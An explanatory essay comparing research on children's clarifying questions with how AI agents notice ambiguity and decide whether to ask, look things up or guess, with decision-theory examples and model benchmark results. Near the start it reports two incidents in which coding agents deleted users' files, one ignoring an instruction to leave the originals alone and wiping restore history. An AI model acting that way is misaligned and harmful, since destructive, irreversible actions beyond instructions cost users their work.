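# What children's questions can teach AI systems about asking for clarification

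## Why compare a child's questions with an AI assistant's

A clarifying question is one a listener asks to learn what the person giving an instruction meant. Children begin asking for information before they can talk, by pointing and looking, and developmental psychologists know in fair detail how the skill develops and where it fails. AI assistants now need the same skill. Many of them work as agents, which are models that carry out a task in steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent that misreads a request may destroy something the user cares about, rather than just write a useless paragraph as a chatbot would.

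### One instruction, four readings

A user who tells an agent to "clean up the old reports folder" may want it to delete the old reports, move them to an archive, sort them into subfolders or give them consistent names. Each of these is an interpretation, meaning one candidate for what the speaker wants. An instruction is ambiguous if it fits two or more different intended outcomes, as this one does. This one is also underspecified, because it doesn't say how old a report must be to count as "old", which the agent needs to know under every interpretation.

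Suppose the agent acts on one reading of the request without telling the user. If it deletes the reports and the user wanted anything else, they are gone unless a backup exists, and the user may not find out until somebody asks for a report. Mistakenly archiving them is much easier to fix. A user who wanted the files deleted still has a full disk, and a user who wanted them sorted has to retrieve them, but either can do so in minutes. Sorting moves every file, so spreadsheet links to the old locations stop working. Renaming also breaks links, and colleagues who search for a report under its old name find nothing. Without a record of the old names, undoing the renaming could take an afternoon.

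Two incidents from the autumn of 2026 show how fast an agent can do damage that is hard to reverse. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told it to work on a copy and leave the originals alone, but the copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the working files. The agent followed the pointers while clearing the copy, and it also wiped the stored history needed to restore the files. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a second agent, which also deleted a year of the professor's lecture notes. Both were errors in carrying out a task, and asking what the user meant would probably not have prevented either.

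### Degrees of belief

An agent that doesn't know which reading is right can still treat some as more likely than others. It can give each a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1, with all of them adding up to 1. It might start with 0.4 on archiving, 0.3 on deleting, 0.2 on sorting and 0.1 on renaming (all the numbers here are invented). Then it finds a message from that morning in which the user complains that the drive is nearly full.

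Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Multiply each belief by the probability of the evidence if that interpretation were the right one, then divide by the total so that the beliefs add up to 1 again. With *h* for an interpretation and *d* for the evidence:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all interpretations)

| Interpretation | Belief at the start | Probability of the complaint under this reading | Product | Belief after the complaint | Belief after the answer "keep the files" |
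|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Delete | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Sort | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Rename | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The complaint makes deletion the most likely reading. An agent that acts on its best guess will now delete the reports, with a 45% chance, by its own estimate, of making the worst mistake on the list. If it instead asks whether the user wants to keep the files, and the user says yes, it can apply the same rule to the answer. That answer has probability 0 if the user wanted deletion and 1 under the other readings, so the probability of deletion falls to 0 and that of archiving rises to 0.8. The agent could still be wrong one time in five, but only in ways that somebody can repair. Statisticians can also calculate a question's expected information gain before anyone answers it. This is the average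 reduction in uncertainty over the possible answers.

### How much children ask, and why psychologists care

Educated people long doubted the value of children's questions. ASCD's *What Children Learn from Questioning* (2015), an article from an American educators' association, traces the doubts to Rousseau, who thought that answers would make children too trusting of adult authority. The psychologists James Sully and Jean Piaget took the endless "why" as a sign that young children believe everything has a purpose. None of them had counted children's questions, which became possible in the 1960s when the Harvard psycholinguist Roger Brown had researchers tape-record small children at home, month after month. Similar transcripts later went into a public database called CHILDES.

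*Children's questions* (Chouinard, 2007) used that database to study four children between the ages of about one and five. ASCD reports 25,000 questions from more than 200 hours of recordings. At home with a familiar adult, the children asked between one and three questions a minute, and *Why Is Toma Late to School Again?* (Ruggeri, Sim and Xu, 2017) gives the average as 107 an hour. That average covers only time spent in conversation with an adult, which is much less than a child's total waking time. About two-thirds of the questions sought information, and the children asked for explanations about 25 times an hour.

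The numbers mattered to Chouinard because of a theory that questions drive children's development. A child who notices a gap, an ambiguity or a contradiction can ask for the missing information when they need it, which is when they are most likely to remember it. For this to work, children have to ask for information and get it, want it for its own sake, ask about things that matter, and learn from the answers. In the transcripts, children kept asking when an adult's reply contained no information, so attention alone did not satisfy them. Diaries from 68 parents showed the same pattern in children too young to talk, who asked with gestures and sounds. Among 112 parent-and-child pairs at three zoos, children asked fewer deep questions about drawings and replicas of animals than about live ones.

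Only the last of the four studies tested whether asking helps. Sixty-seven four-year-olds had to work out which of two things was in a box, and half of them could ask questions first. Those children identified the object significantly more often than the others. *Questions* (Jirout and Klahr, 2020) gives their score as five trials out of six. They were as likely to ask something like "does it purr?" as the easier "is it purple?", so they drew on what they knew about cats as well as what they could see.

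Four American children are a weak basis for claims about children in general. *Children's Questions in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Gauvain, Munroe and Beebe, 2013) compared them with 96 children in Belize, Kenya, Nepal and American Samoa, using observations from 1978 and 1979. Information-seeking questions made up 10.0% of what the 96 children said, against 13.3% for the Americans, a difference that was not statistically significant. But requests for an explanation made up only 4.5% of their information-seeking questions, against about 24% for the Americans. Gauvain and colleagues suspect that asking an elder "why?" can seem like a challenge to authority. The settings also differed, since the American children mostly had their mothers to themselves and the others were usually among other children. Either way, how often a child asks depends partly on what the people nearby will tolerate.

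A second problem with the comparison to AI is that most of these questions have nothing to do with instructions. "What did you say?" is a clarifying question, unlike "Why doesn't the butter stay on top of hot toast?" In *Question-asking in childhood*, Ronfard, Zambrana and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on children from infancy to age ten and found too little to analyze different kinds of questions separately. They assume that the age trends hold for all kinds and leave others to test this.

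Their review is still the best map of the skill. It has four components:

- **Initiation:** realising that information is missing and needed.
- **Formulation:** working out what to ask for and putting it into words.
- **Expression:** deciding whether to voice the question, and to whom.
- **Response evaluation and follow-up:** judging the answer, then stopping, rephrasing or asking something new.

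The agent with the reports folder has to do all of this. It must notice that "clean up" could mean several things, find a question that distinguishes them, and decide whether to interrupt the user or look for a retention policy on the drive. If the user replies "just tidy it", the agent must recognise that it has learned almost nothing. The components don't always happen in order. For instance, a child with a friendly adult nearby may put less effort into the wording because it's easy to ask again.

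### A proposal for machines

In *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023) argue that engineers should build on what children do. They start from inferential social learning, an account of human learning in which children interpret an adult's words by considering what the adult knows and wants, rather than simply absorbing whatever adults say. A helpful adult, in turn, picks examples to suit the child, which is called pedagogical sampling.

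A machine could treat human input the same way. People labelling a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge may write the bridge's name, "San Francisco" or just "bridge", depending on what they recognise and whom the label is for. A system that took this into account could learn more from each label. It could also give more weight to reliable raters and avoid learning from malicious ones.

Gweon and colleagues describe a robot that starts vacuuming while its owner is trying to nap. The owner says, "Don't do that again!" A robot that took this as a blanket ban would never vacuum again. Gweon and colleagues want one that works out that the noise was the problem and finishes the job when the owner is awake or out. They admit that even settling what "that" refers to is hard, and that cognitive scientists don't fully understand how people do it. The paper is an opinion piece with no experiment, and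 its robot relies on inference alone. Asking "Shall I do it later?" would lead the robot to the same conclusion with less guesswork, but it would further disturb the owner's nap.

### Why not go straight to the statistics?

The mathematics of informative questions comes from information theory and statistics rather than from observing children, so an engineer can take the formula from a textbook. The measure Ruggeri and colleagues use to score children's questions goes back to Claude Shannon's work on entropy in 1948 and Dennis Lindley's on the information in experiments in 1956. They find that children's judgements may track this measure, but think it unlikely that children or adults calculate it the way a computer model does. A language model also learns from an enormous quantity of text, without a toddler's years of pointing at things and hearing what they are, so there is little reason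 to expect its abilities to develop in the same order as a child's. Gweon and colleagues accept much of this. They write that machines learn and reason in ways "qualitatively different from humans", and that an account of communication between people "cannot be blindly applied" to machines, which may not share human concepts.

These points are correct, and they are a serious objection to copying children wholesale. But the formula can rank questions only after someone has supplied the interpretations and their probabilities, as the table did in the folder example. A working agent also has to notice that there is more than one reading, think of candidate questions, find someone to ask and understand the reply. It could calculate information gain perfectly and still fail at all of these. Studies of children are useful here because they show that a child can have some parts of the skill without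 others, and roughly when each part appears.

By the end of the preschool years, children look for information in response to the same cues as adults, according to Ronfard and colleagues. Their ability to word questions develops more slowly. Three- and four-year-olds who want to know what an unfamiliar gadget is for tend to ask "What is it?", which may get them only its name. Preschoolers can tell who is a reliable source, but often fail to use that knowledge when they also have to come up with the question. Toddlers persist when a reply is uninformative, but even children of primary-school age may keep asking after they have the answer.

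Children also seem to recognise a good question before they can invent one. In experiments by Ruggeri and colleagues, five-year-olds picked the more informative of two questions, even when the better type changed with the situation. People also quote a figure from a 1982 study that the team describes, but it is weaker evidence. Five-year-olds in that study produced no questions that covered a whole group of possibilities, and they chose such a question 46% of the time, which is about what guessing between two options would produce.

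The parts are not fully independent either. Jirout and Klahr gave separate tasks to 115 children aged four to seven, and those who asked more questions to solve a problem were also better at recognising which questions would help. The age at which children succeed also depends on the task. Preschoolers who can ask a question to tell a cat from a ball have trouble telling apart four clowns that differ in colour and expression. In *Seeking New Information With Old Questions*, a more recent experiment that used pictures of monsters, both children and adults asked a wide variety of questions, and the most common forms were the same in both groups.

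AI systems need not develop questioning skills in the order children do. But the comparison shows why a single overall score can mislead, since it would hide differences between these skills. A four-year-old who asks a poor question may recognize a better one on hearing it, and a model that never asks questions may be able to write an excellent one on request. Psychologists also developed their methods to study minds whose workings they could not observe directly, including those of infants and other species. Gweon and colleagues see this as a reason to try the same methods on AI.

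### Three tests of transfer

A finding about children can be true and still be no use to anyone who builds assistants. For each step in resolving an unclear instruction, three things need checking:

1. What do children compute at this step?
2. Do AI systems do it already?
3. Does supplying it improve the systems' results?

Comparing people and models on the same task can show whether AI systems already ask for clarification as people do. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares them on a task in which a builder places blocks by following an architect's instructions. Human builders kept checking as they went along, with remarks such as "like that?", and sometimes broke in to guess the pattern the architect had in mind. The language models did neither. When the architect gave a colour and a number but no orientation, though, people and models asked much the same question.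 Newer models may behave differently.

We can tell whether supplying a skill improves results only if we can measure those results. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single well-chosen clarifying question improved search results, and adds that systems still rarely ask. The paper itself studies a harder case, "soft attributes", which are descriptions whose meaning varies with the person using them, so there is no correct answer to check a clarification against. The reports folder is an easier case because the user can open it afterwards and see whether the files are still there.

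## Noticing that an instruction is ambiguous

A listener who takes an ambiguous instruction to be clear has no reason to ask about it. Noticing the ambiguity is harder than it sounds, because an ambiguous instruction usually doesn't look incomplete. "Clean up the old reports folder" contains only familiar words, and whichever meaning comes to mind first will fit them.

Children notice an unfamiliar word much more easily than an ambiguous familiar one. At 13 months, infants check a speaker's gaze more often when a new word could name either of two unfamiliar objects than when there is only one. Morisseau, Davies and Matthews (2013), in *How do 3- and 5-year-olds respond to under- and over-informative utterances?*, point out that a familiar word provides no such cue. The child has to detect the ambiguity without it.

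### Children who ask and children who guess

In the 1970s the psychologists Ellen Markman and Elizabeth and Peter Robinson raised the possibility that young children notice a faulty message only when they can't act on it. Early experiments suggested that children were bad at noticing ambiguity. *Can children resist making interpretations when uncertain?* (Beck, Robinson and Freeth, 2007) describes a typical one. A child sees a picture of a strawberry and a picture of a tomato, and the experimenter hides one of them behind a card so that only a small patch of red shows. Children younger than about seven say they know which picture it is. They keep saying so even after wrong guesses, and even when the experimenter gives them an incentive to be cautious.

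The Robinsons found in 1977 that young children also tended to blame the listener rather than the speaker when communication failed. In a 1981 study by Singer and Flavell, five-year-olds' opinion of a message depended on whether the listener said he could follow it, while seven-year-olds could judge the message on its own. Yet in another experiment by Flavell's group that year, five- and six-year-olds who were building a model from ambiguous instructions paused and looked puzzled, but then tended to say they knew what to do and seldom asked for clarification.

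Morisseau and colleagues studied what children do when nobody asks them to judge the message. Sixty French-speaking children in Lyon, half aged three and half aged five, moved pictures around a grid at an experimenter's request. On four trials the request fitted two pictures, such as "the banana" when there was both a peeled banana and an unpeeled one. Children faced no penalty for guessing, because the experimenter accepted either picture.

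Five-year-olds asked for clarification on an average of 2.4 of the four trials, and three-year-olds on an average of 1.1. Most put the question into words, but the count includes children who stared at the experimenter without picking anything up. No child in either group asked about a clear request.

The two age groups also differed on the trials where children didn't ask. Five-year-olds took longer to pick up one of two banana pictures than to pick up a picture with no match, so some of them had probably noticed the problem and guessed anyway. Three-year-olds didn't slow down for the matching pictures, and Morisseau and colleagues conclude that the three-year-olds who didn't ask had probably not noticed the second one. Five-year-olds also slowed down when a request contained too much information, such as "the cat with a tail" when there was only one cat, and a few asked whether there was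 another cat.

Beck and colleagues got a much worse result from slightly older children. An experimenter hid a toy in one of three envelopes and read out a clue, such as the envelope's colour. On half of the trials, the clue fitted two envelopes. A second clue always followed, and the child could either move a doll to an envelope at once or stand it by the next clue to wait. Children passed if they made the right choice on at least three of four trials. Only 44% of the 5- and 6-year-olds passed, compared with 95% of the 7- and 8-year-olds. Children who guessed after an ambiguous clue never found the toy, but all except one of those who guessed on the first ambiguous trial guessed again on the second.

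A second experiment took the choice away. Each child had a rubber stamp and a sheet of four similar pictures, such as boys in trousers of different colours. The experimenter slowly slid a card off a copy of one picture and told the child to stamp the matching picture on the sheet as soon as they knew which one it was. Of 39 five- and six-year-olds, 87% got at least five of six trials right. Another 41 children saw the same pictures half covered and had to say whether they really knew which one it was. Only 39% of them got at least five of six right.

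The children with stamps weren't just slow to respond. On 85% of trials where the first half of the picture gave the answer away, they stamped before the second half appeared. The practice rounds may account for part of the gap, because the experimenter told the stamping group "don't stamp yet" during theirs.

### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Five-year-olds in Lyon often asked when they should have, but five- and six-year-olds in Birmingham often failed to wait when they should have. These results conflict partly because of the scoring. The Lyon children asked on an average of 2.4 out of four trials, or 60%. In the envelope game, the younger Birmingham children chose to wait on an average of 1.2 of the two ambiguous trials, also 60%. But the Birmingham children also waited needlessly after about a quarter of the clear clues, and those errors also counted in deciding whether they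 passed.

Equal rates don't mean the children were equally skilled, though. In Birmingham, a child who picked at random between the two options would wait half the time, so 60% is close to chance, although the children did wait more often after ambiguous clues than after clear ones. In Lyon, 60% is a good rate, because a child who saw nothing wrong with "the banana" would never ask about it.

The tasks also made different demands. In Lyon, both bananas were in plain view and the adult who could answer was looking at the child, so "Which one?" was an ordinary thing to say. In the envelope game, the child had to compare two courses of action and foresee that the next clue would help. The stamp game required neither, since the experimenter had already given the child a rule to follow. Beck and colleagues do not credit children in the stamp game with understanding ambiguity. They argue that,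 from the child's point of view, the task was simply to wait for a match.

### Why young children guess

One explanation is premature closure, which Acredolo and Horobin proposed in 1987. The child accepts the first thing that fits the message and stops looking. The message then seems like a good one because it led to an answer. Experiments by David Klahr and colleagues fit this explanation well. The researchers showed four- and five-year-olds a model made of red pieces and opened four boxes of pieces one at a time. When only one of the open boxes contained red pieces, the children said they could tell which box the model came from, even though other boxes were still shut.

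Children do find the second object that fits an ambiguous clue, which is evidence against premature closure. In *The Development of Preschoolers’ Appreciation of Communicative Ambiguity*, Nilsen and Graham tested 34 children at four, four and a half and five years old. An experimenter hid a sticker under one of two objects, and a dog puppet gave another adult a clue to where it was. Some clues were ambiguous, such as "It's under the small cup" when there was a small red cup and a small blue one. The children spent 47% of their looking time on the object without the sticker after ambiguous clues, compared with 27% after clear ones. They showed this difference from the age of four, even when they had seen where the sticker was hidden.

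The children's judgments of the clues lagged behind their eye movements. At four, they couldn't reliably say which clues were "good" and which were "tricky". At five, they called 78% of the ambiguous clues and 26% of the clear ones tricky when they hadn't seen the hiding place. These figures exclude ten children who didn't consistently understand the word "tricky". Looking longer at the second object didn't predict better judgments, either at the time or later.

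Four-year-olds with better inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an obvious response, were also better six months and a year later at recognising that a clue would puzzle an adult when the children themselves knew the answer. In one test of inhibitory control, children had to say "night" when they saw a picture of the sun. The sample was small and Nilsen and Graham tested many correlations, so the finding needs repeating.

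Beck and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the decision. A child choosing between guessing and waiting may have to imagine the outcome of each, which could be too much to keep in mind at once. This would explain why the stamp game is so much easier than the envelope game. It doesn't explain as well why children say they know an answer when they don't, since saying whether they know requires no planning.

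For that reason Beck and colleagues think their results may fit better with a different idea, which Michael Chandler and others developed. They argue that until about seven, children haven't grasped that two people can reasonably read the same message in two ways. A five-year-old may think of both the strawberry and the tomato without seeing that the red patch causes the doubt. Nilsen and Graham's results suggest that children gain some of this understanding earlier, at least when the task is easy.

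Other psychologists have suggested that children realise they are guessing but think a guess is better than no answer. If so, they should have stamped too early in the stamp game, but few did.

No single account explains all of these findings. By age four, children's main problem can't be failing to find the second candidate, at least when both candidates are in view. But premature closure still describes well the three-year-olds in Lyon who neither asked nor slowed down.

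### Models that label ambiguity and answer anyway

In *CLAMBER*, an early test with 12,000 items, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) found that the language models of the time were poor at identifying ambiguous requests. Having a model reason step by step, or showing it worked examples, helped only marginally and could make it overconfident.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured noticing and asking separately, much as Nilsen and Graham recorded both eye movements and opinions. They gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, of which human annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is one of their examples, since a different actress played her in each of the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one test the models had to say whether each question was ambiguous. In the other they had to answer it, and a further model checked whether the reply contained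 a clarifying question. These are the results for five of the ten, in percent:

| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled correctly | Clear questions labelled correctly | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 38.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 38.4 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 69.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
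| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 94.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Most of the models labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly, but none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. When given relevant Wikipedia passages, the models asked even less often. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing".

Saying that the models "know" when a question is ambiguous overstates their ability. A model that called every question ambiguous would label all the ambiguous ones correctly, and several of these models tended to overuse the label. GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous. When accuracy on the two kinds of question is weighted equally, the models score between 51% and 62%, and random guessing would score 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more often than any other model, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie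 had also told the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged them from asking.

Newer models still tend to answer first. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on ambiguous trivia questions, database queries and requests for charts. A model played the user. It knew which reading was wanted and would reveal it if the tested model asked a relevant question or gave a wrong answer. With no hint that a request was ambiguous, both tested models usually answered straight away. They made between 0.8 and 1.2 wrong assumptions per conversation, although the average request left only one or two details open.

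Models behave very differently when a test lists asking as an available action. For *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) wrote 173 ambiguous questions about company accounts, such as "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" The answer is $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the segment that contains its apps. An agent could search the accounts, ask a simulated user a yes-or-no question, or give an answer. GPT-5 asked at least one question on 98.8% of the items, usually about the right kind of ambiguity, but it gave the intended figure only 20.2% of the time.

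Every item in the test was ambiguous, so an agent that always asks would get a perfect score. GPT-5's 98.8% therefore doesn't show that it can tell when a question is needed.

A model can't detect that a question is ambiguous if it can produce only one of the correct answers. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The paper calls the number of correct answers the question's world ambiguity, and the number a particular model can produce its model ambiguity. Here the world ambiguity is at least two. For a model that has learned only about the 2016 film, the model ambiguity is one, and more careful processing won't reveal the other answer. Larger models could produce more of the correct answers, but even the best fell well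 short of the full set.

Beck and colleagues make the same point about infants. In a 2007 study by Saylor and Ganea, an experimenter asked children aged 14 to 20 months "Where's the ball?" when there were two balls, and the children went for the one they and the experimenter had played with. The infants probably never found the request ambiguous, though an onlooker would.

### Semantic collapse

A popular way to detect ambiguity is to give a model the same request several times and compare the results. If they differ, the system asks the user a question; otherwise it goes ahead. Suppose the agent with the reports folder puts the probability of deletion at 0.55 and archiving at 0.36, as it did after reading the complaint about disk space. If its answers matched those probabilities, it would propose deletion in five or six runs out of ten and archiving in three or four. An agent with semantic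 collapse proposes deletion all ten times, so the system goes ahead without asking.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured this in computer programming, where a machine can check whether two readings differ. They had a model write up to ten programs for the same task and ran them on the same inputs. They counted programs that gave identical outputs on every input as one interpretation, however different the code looked. If all the programs for a task counted as one interpretation, the model had collapsed on that task.

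Collapse to a single interpretation is harmful only if the user wanted a different one. One task called for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time. The task's author wanted the largest whole number, but nobody could have known that from the description.

Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Detrimental collapse affected 10% to 16% of 378 beginners' tasks as originally worded, and 23% to 55% of versions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. On a second set of short tasks, the rate started at about 3% and also rose with vaguer wording. On competition problems, it was between 18% and 32%, and vaguer wording made almost no difference. Those problems are hard, so some of the failures may be wrong solutions rather than misreadings.

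A method that asks only when programs disagree can't detect a collapsed task, because ten matching programs look the same whether they are right or wrong. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a method with GPT-4.1-mini and a simulated user who knew the intended program. Asking questions raised the share of tasks solved from 36.4% to 51.3% on the ambiguous versions of the beginners' tasks, though the model had solved about 76% with the original wording. The model still settled on a wrong program without asking anything on 23% of these ambiguous versions and on half of the contradictory ones. Some of the questions it did ask were irrelevant, because the method builds them from differences between the programs. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an unusual input, it asks the user about unusual inputs.

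Drawing more samples is an expensive remedy. If a model produces another reading with probability *ε* on each try, the chance of missing it in *k* tries is (1 − *ε*)^*k*. Ten tries will miss a reading that has a 5% probability about 60% of the time. A 95% chance of catching a reading that has a 1% probability requires about 300 tries, which Richter and Papadakis say would cost over $391 for the 378 beginners' tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Making the model's output more random costs nothing extra and reduced detrimental collapse a little, from 15.1% to 10.3% of those tasks with their original wording.

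Dutta and colleagues' results suggest the same about a newer model. They tested a method that samples eight guesses at the user's meaning and asks a question if the guesses vary enough. With this method, GPT-5.4 made 0.86 wrong assumptions per trivia conversation, compared with 0.81 without it, and improved only slightly on the other two kinds of request. They didn't check for collapse, so the cause could be something else.

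### How far the likeness goes

A model with semantic collapse and a five-year-old looking at a patch of red both settle on one reading and don't mention the other. Semantic collapse closely resembles premature closure, but premature closure is a theory about a process, in which a search ends at the first match, and Richter and Papadakis saw only finished programs. A model could give the same reading ten times because it stopped at the first one that fitted, because it represented several and picked the most likely each time, or because it never had a second one available, like the model that has learned of only one *Jungle Book* film.

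Psychologists could separate such possibilities in children by recording hesitation and eye movements and by changing the task. Changing the task affects models differently. The younger Birmingham children did badly when they had to choose explicitly between acting and waiting, whereas GPT-5 asked almost every time when asking was on the list of actions. Given a simple rule, to stamp as soon as they knew, most children waited when they should and acted when they could. When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, its wrong assumptions about trivia fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but its repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83. The comparison is rough because the children only had to wait, not think of a question.

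The proposed causes also differ. Su and Cardie suspect that models answer directly because human raters rewarded direct answers during training, though they didn't test this. If they are right, rewarding questions instead should change this behavior. The children with the strawberry and the tomato said they knew even though they had incentives to be cautious.

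## Deciding whether to ask, look it up or go ahead

An agent that notices two readings of an instruction can ask which one is right, look for the answer elsewhere before asking, or act on the more likely reading. The best choice depends on how unsure the agent is, how much harm a wrong guess would do and how much trouble a question would cause.

### What a question is worth

The value of asking is how much better the outcome is likely to be after an answer, minus the cost of the question. If the agent measures everything by what it costs the user, in minutes for example, the formula is:

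Value of asking = *L*(now) − *L*(after) − *c*

*L*(now) is the expected loss from the best action the agent can take now. To find it, the agent multiplies each action's loss under each interpretation by the probability of that interpretation, then adds up the products for each action. The lowest total is *L*(now). For *L*(after), the agent repeats the calculation with the beliefs it would hold after each possible answer, then averages the results, weighted by the probability of each answer. The loss from asking the question itself is *c*. If *L*(now) − *L*(after) − *c* is above zero, asking is better than acting on the best guess.

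Expected information gain, by contrast, does not depend on what the agent will do with the answer. Even an answer that removes all doubt is useless if the agent would have done the same thing without it.

Suppose the agent with the reports folder knows that the user wants the reports sorted into subfolders. It thinks there is a 70% chance that they want them sorted by year and a 30% chance by client. Asking would take 5 minutes of the user's time, including the time to get back to other work, and would settle the matter. If spreadsheets link to the reports, sorting them the wrong way will mean 60 minutes of repairs for somebody. The expected repair time is then 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes if the agent sorts by year without asking, and 0 if it asks first. The value of asking is 18 − 0 − 5 = 13 minutes, so the agent should ask.

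If nothing links to the reports, a mistake takes only 10 minutes to fix. The expected time lost by guessing falls to 3 minutes, and the value of asking falls to 3 − 0 − 5 = −2 minutes. The agent should therefore go ahead, even though its guess about what the user wants is no more likely to be right. Asking and guessing break even when a mistake takes about 17 minutes to fix.

There may also be a note on the drive that explains how the team files things. Say that a search for it takes one minute and settles the matter half the time, and that otherwise the agent is back at 70% and 30%. These are the expected costs of the four plans, in minutes:

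| Plan | A wrong guess costs 60 | A wrong guess costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and sort by year | 18 | 3 |
| Ask | 5 | 5 |
| Search, then ask if still unsure | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Search, then guess if still unsure | 10 | 2.5 |

Searching first is the best option in both columns, because half the time a one-minute search makes the question or the guess unnecessary. But when the search fails, the agent still has to choose correctly between asking and guessing. If mistakes are serious, searching and then guessing is twice as bad as asking straight away.

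The same arithmetic applies to a second search. When asking would take 5 minutes, another minute of searching is worthwhile only if it has a better than one-in-five chance of finding the answer. After a few failed searches, the chance is probably lower than that.

Some information can't be looked up. In *The development of children's information gathering*, Fitneva, Lam and Dunfield (2013) studied how four- and six-year-olds choose between looking and asking, comparing visible properties, such as hair colour, with invisible ones, such as whether somebody knows French. An AI system may find a team's filing system written down, but a user may not have recorded their plans for a particular folder anywhere.

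### Two kinds of doubt

The formula works only if the agent's probabilities are well calibrated. An agent with semantic collapse gives its one reading a probability of 1, so it values asking at −5 minutes however much time a mistake would waste. Ordinary overconfidence has a similar effect. An agent that is 95% sure when it should be 70% sure will expect guessing to waste 3 minutes instead of 18, and won't ask.

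Models are often overconfident. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models state their confidence at every step of a task. GPT-5.1's stated confidence was higher than its success rate on all five sets of tasks.

A single confidence figure may also be low either because the task is difficult or because the request is unclear, and the user can usually help only with an unclear request. Matsnev therefore had agents give two numbers, one for how likely the next action was to help and one for how much the user had left unsaid. If the second number reached 0.5, the agent had to ask. Matsnev tested this on shopping and household tasks, after removing details such as the colour of a shirt from half of them.

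The agents' decisions about when to ask improved. Matsnev scored them with a measure that rewards asking about unclear requests and penalises asking about clear ones. On the household tasks, the average score was 73% higher than with a single confidence figure. But average success across all five sets of tasks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Three of those sets contained no deliberately unclear requests, so agents had little to gain from assessing whether the request was clear. Matsnev read failed runs and found agents that had spent much of their reasoning on whether the goal was clear and very little on what to do next.

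### Children ask for help when they are unsure

Infants can use help selectively, at least after an adult has shown them that it is available. In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) tested 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and 3 to 12 seconds later the infant pointed to a box and got whatever was under it. On some trials a curtain blocked the infant's view of the hiding, so the infant could only guess. Half the infants had learned in two practice trials that if they looked at their parent, the parent would push the correct box forward. The others had no such practice, and their parents didn't respond.

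When they pointed, the trained infants chose the right box 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the untrained ones. The trained infants made fewer wrong choices but no more right ones, which suggests they asked for help mainly when they would otherwise have been wrong. The 21 trained infants included in one analysis asked more often when they hadn't seen the toy go in, and also after longer delays.

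Fourteen of the 40 trained infants never asked, and they did no better than the untrained group. Some untrained infants looked at their parents too, but no more often on hard trials than on easy ones. Goupil and colleagues conclude that the infants could sense their own uncertainty but had to learn that they could respond to it by asking. The researchers excluded 51 other infants, 21 of whom hadn't pointed to a box in practice, so the results may describe unusually cooperative children.

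Even the trained infants asked less often than they should have according to the formula. Looking at the parent took almost no effort and reliably got them the toy, yet they averaged 1.4 requests in up to ten trials and were wrong about a third of the time when they pointed.

*Young Children's Help‐Seeking as Active Information Gathering* (Vredenburgh and Kushnir, 2016) reports that preschoolers asked for help more on difficult steps of a task, and that less competent children asked more often. *Help-Seeking As A Cause of Young Children's Collaboration* (Vredenburgh and Kushnir, 2013) gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Forty children, averaging about four years and four months old, built toys out of plastic rings by following pictures. Each child first built a boat alone and was scored out of 40. Eighteen children then built two more toys without help, and their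 mistakes showed how hard each step was. The other 22 built the same toys beside an experimenter who had offered to help whenever they wanted.

Each extra point of difficulty on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a child would ask for help by 2.3. Each extra point a child scored on the boat reduced those odds by 7%. The least competent children asked for help on every one of the hardest steps. On harder steps, children also wanted the experimenter to do more, such as complete the step for them instead of just confirming where a piece went. Age and sex made no measurable difference. Neither did how far the child had got, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

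In *Gender and Age Effects Interact in Preschoolers' Help-Seeking*, a 2012 study of 62 preschoolers working on a puzzle with an adult, girls sought more help during the difficult parts. In *Help me understand*, Selmeczy, Ghetti and colleagues (2021) found that eight- and nine-year-olds were more likely than older children and teenagers to seek help unnecessarily, after they had already got something right.

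Infants also appear to choose between asking and investigating for themselves. Gweon and Schulz found that 16-month-olds who couldn't get a toy to work asked for help more often if they themselves were the more likely cause of the failure, and tended to try another toy if the first toy was the more likely cause.

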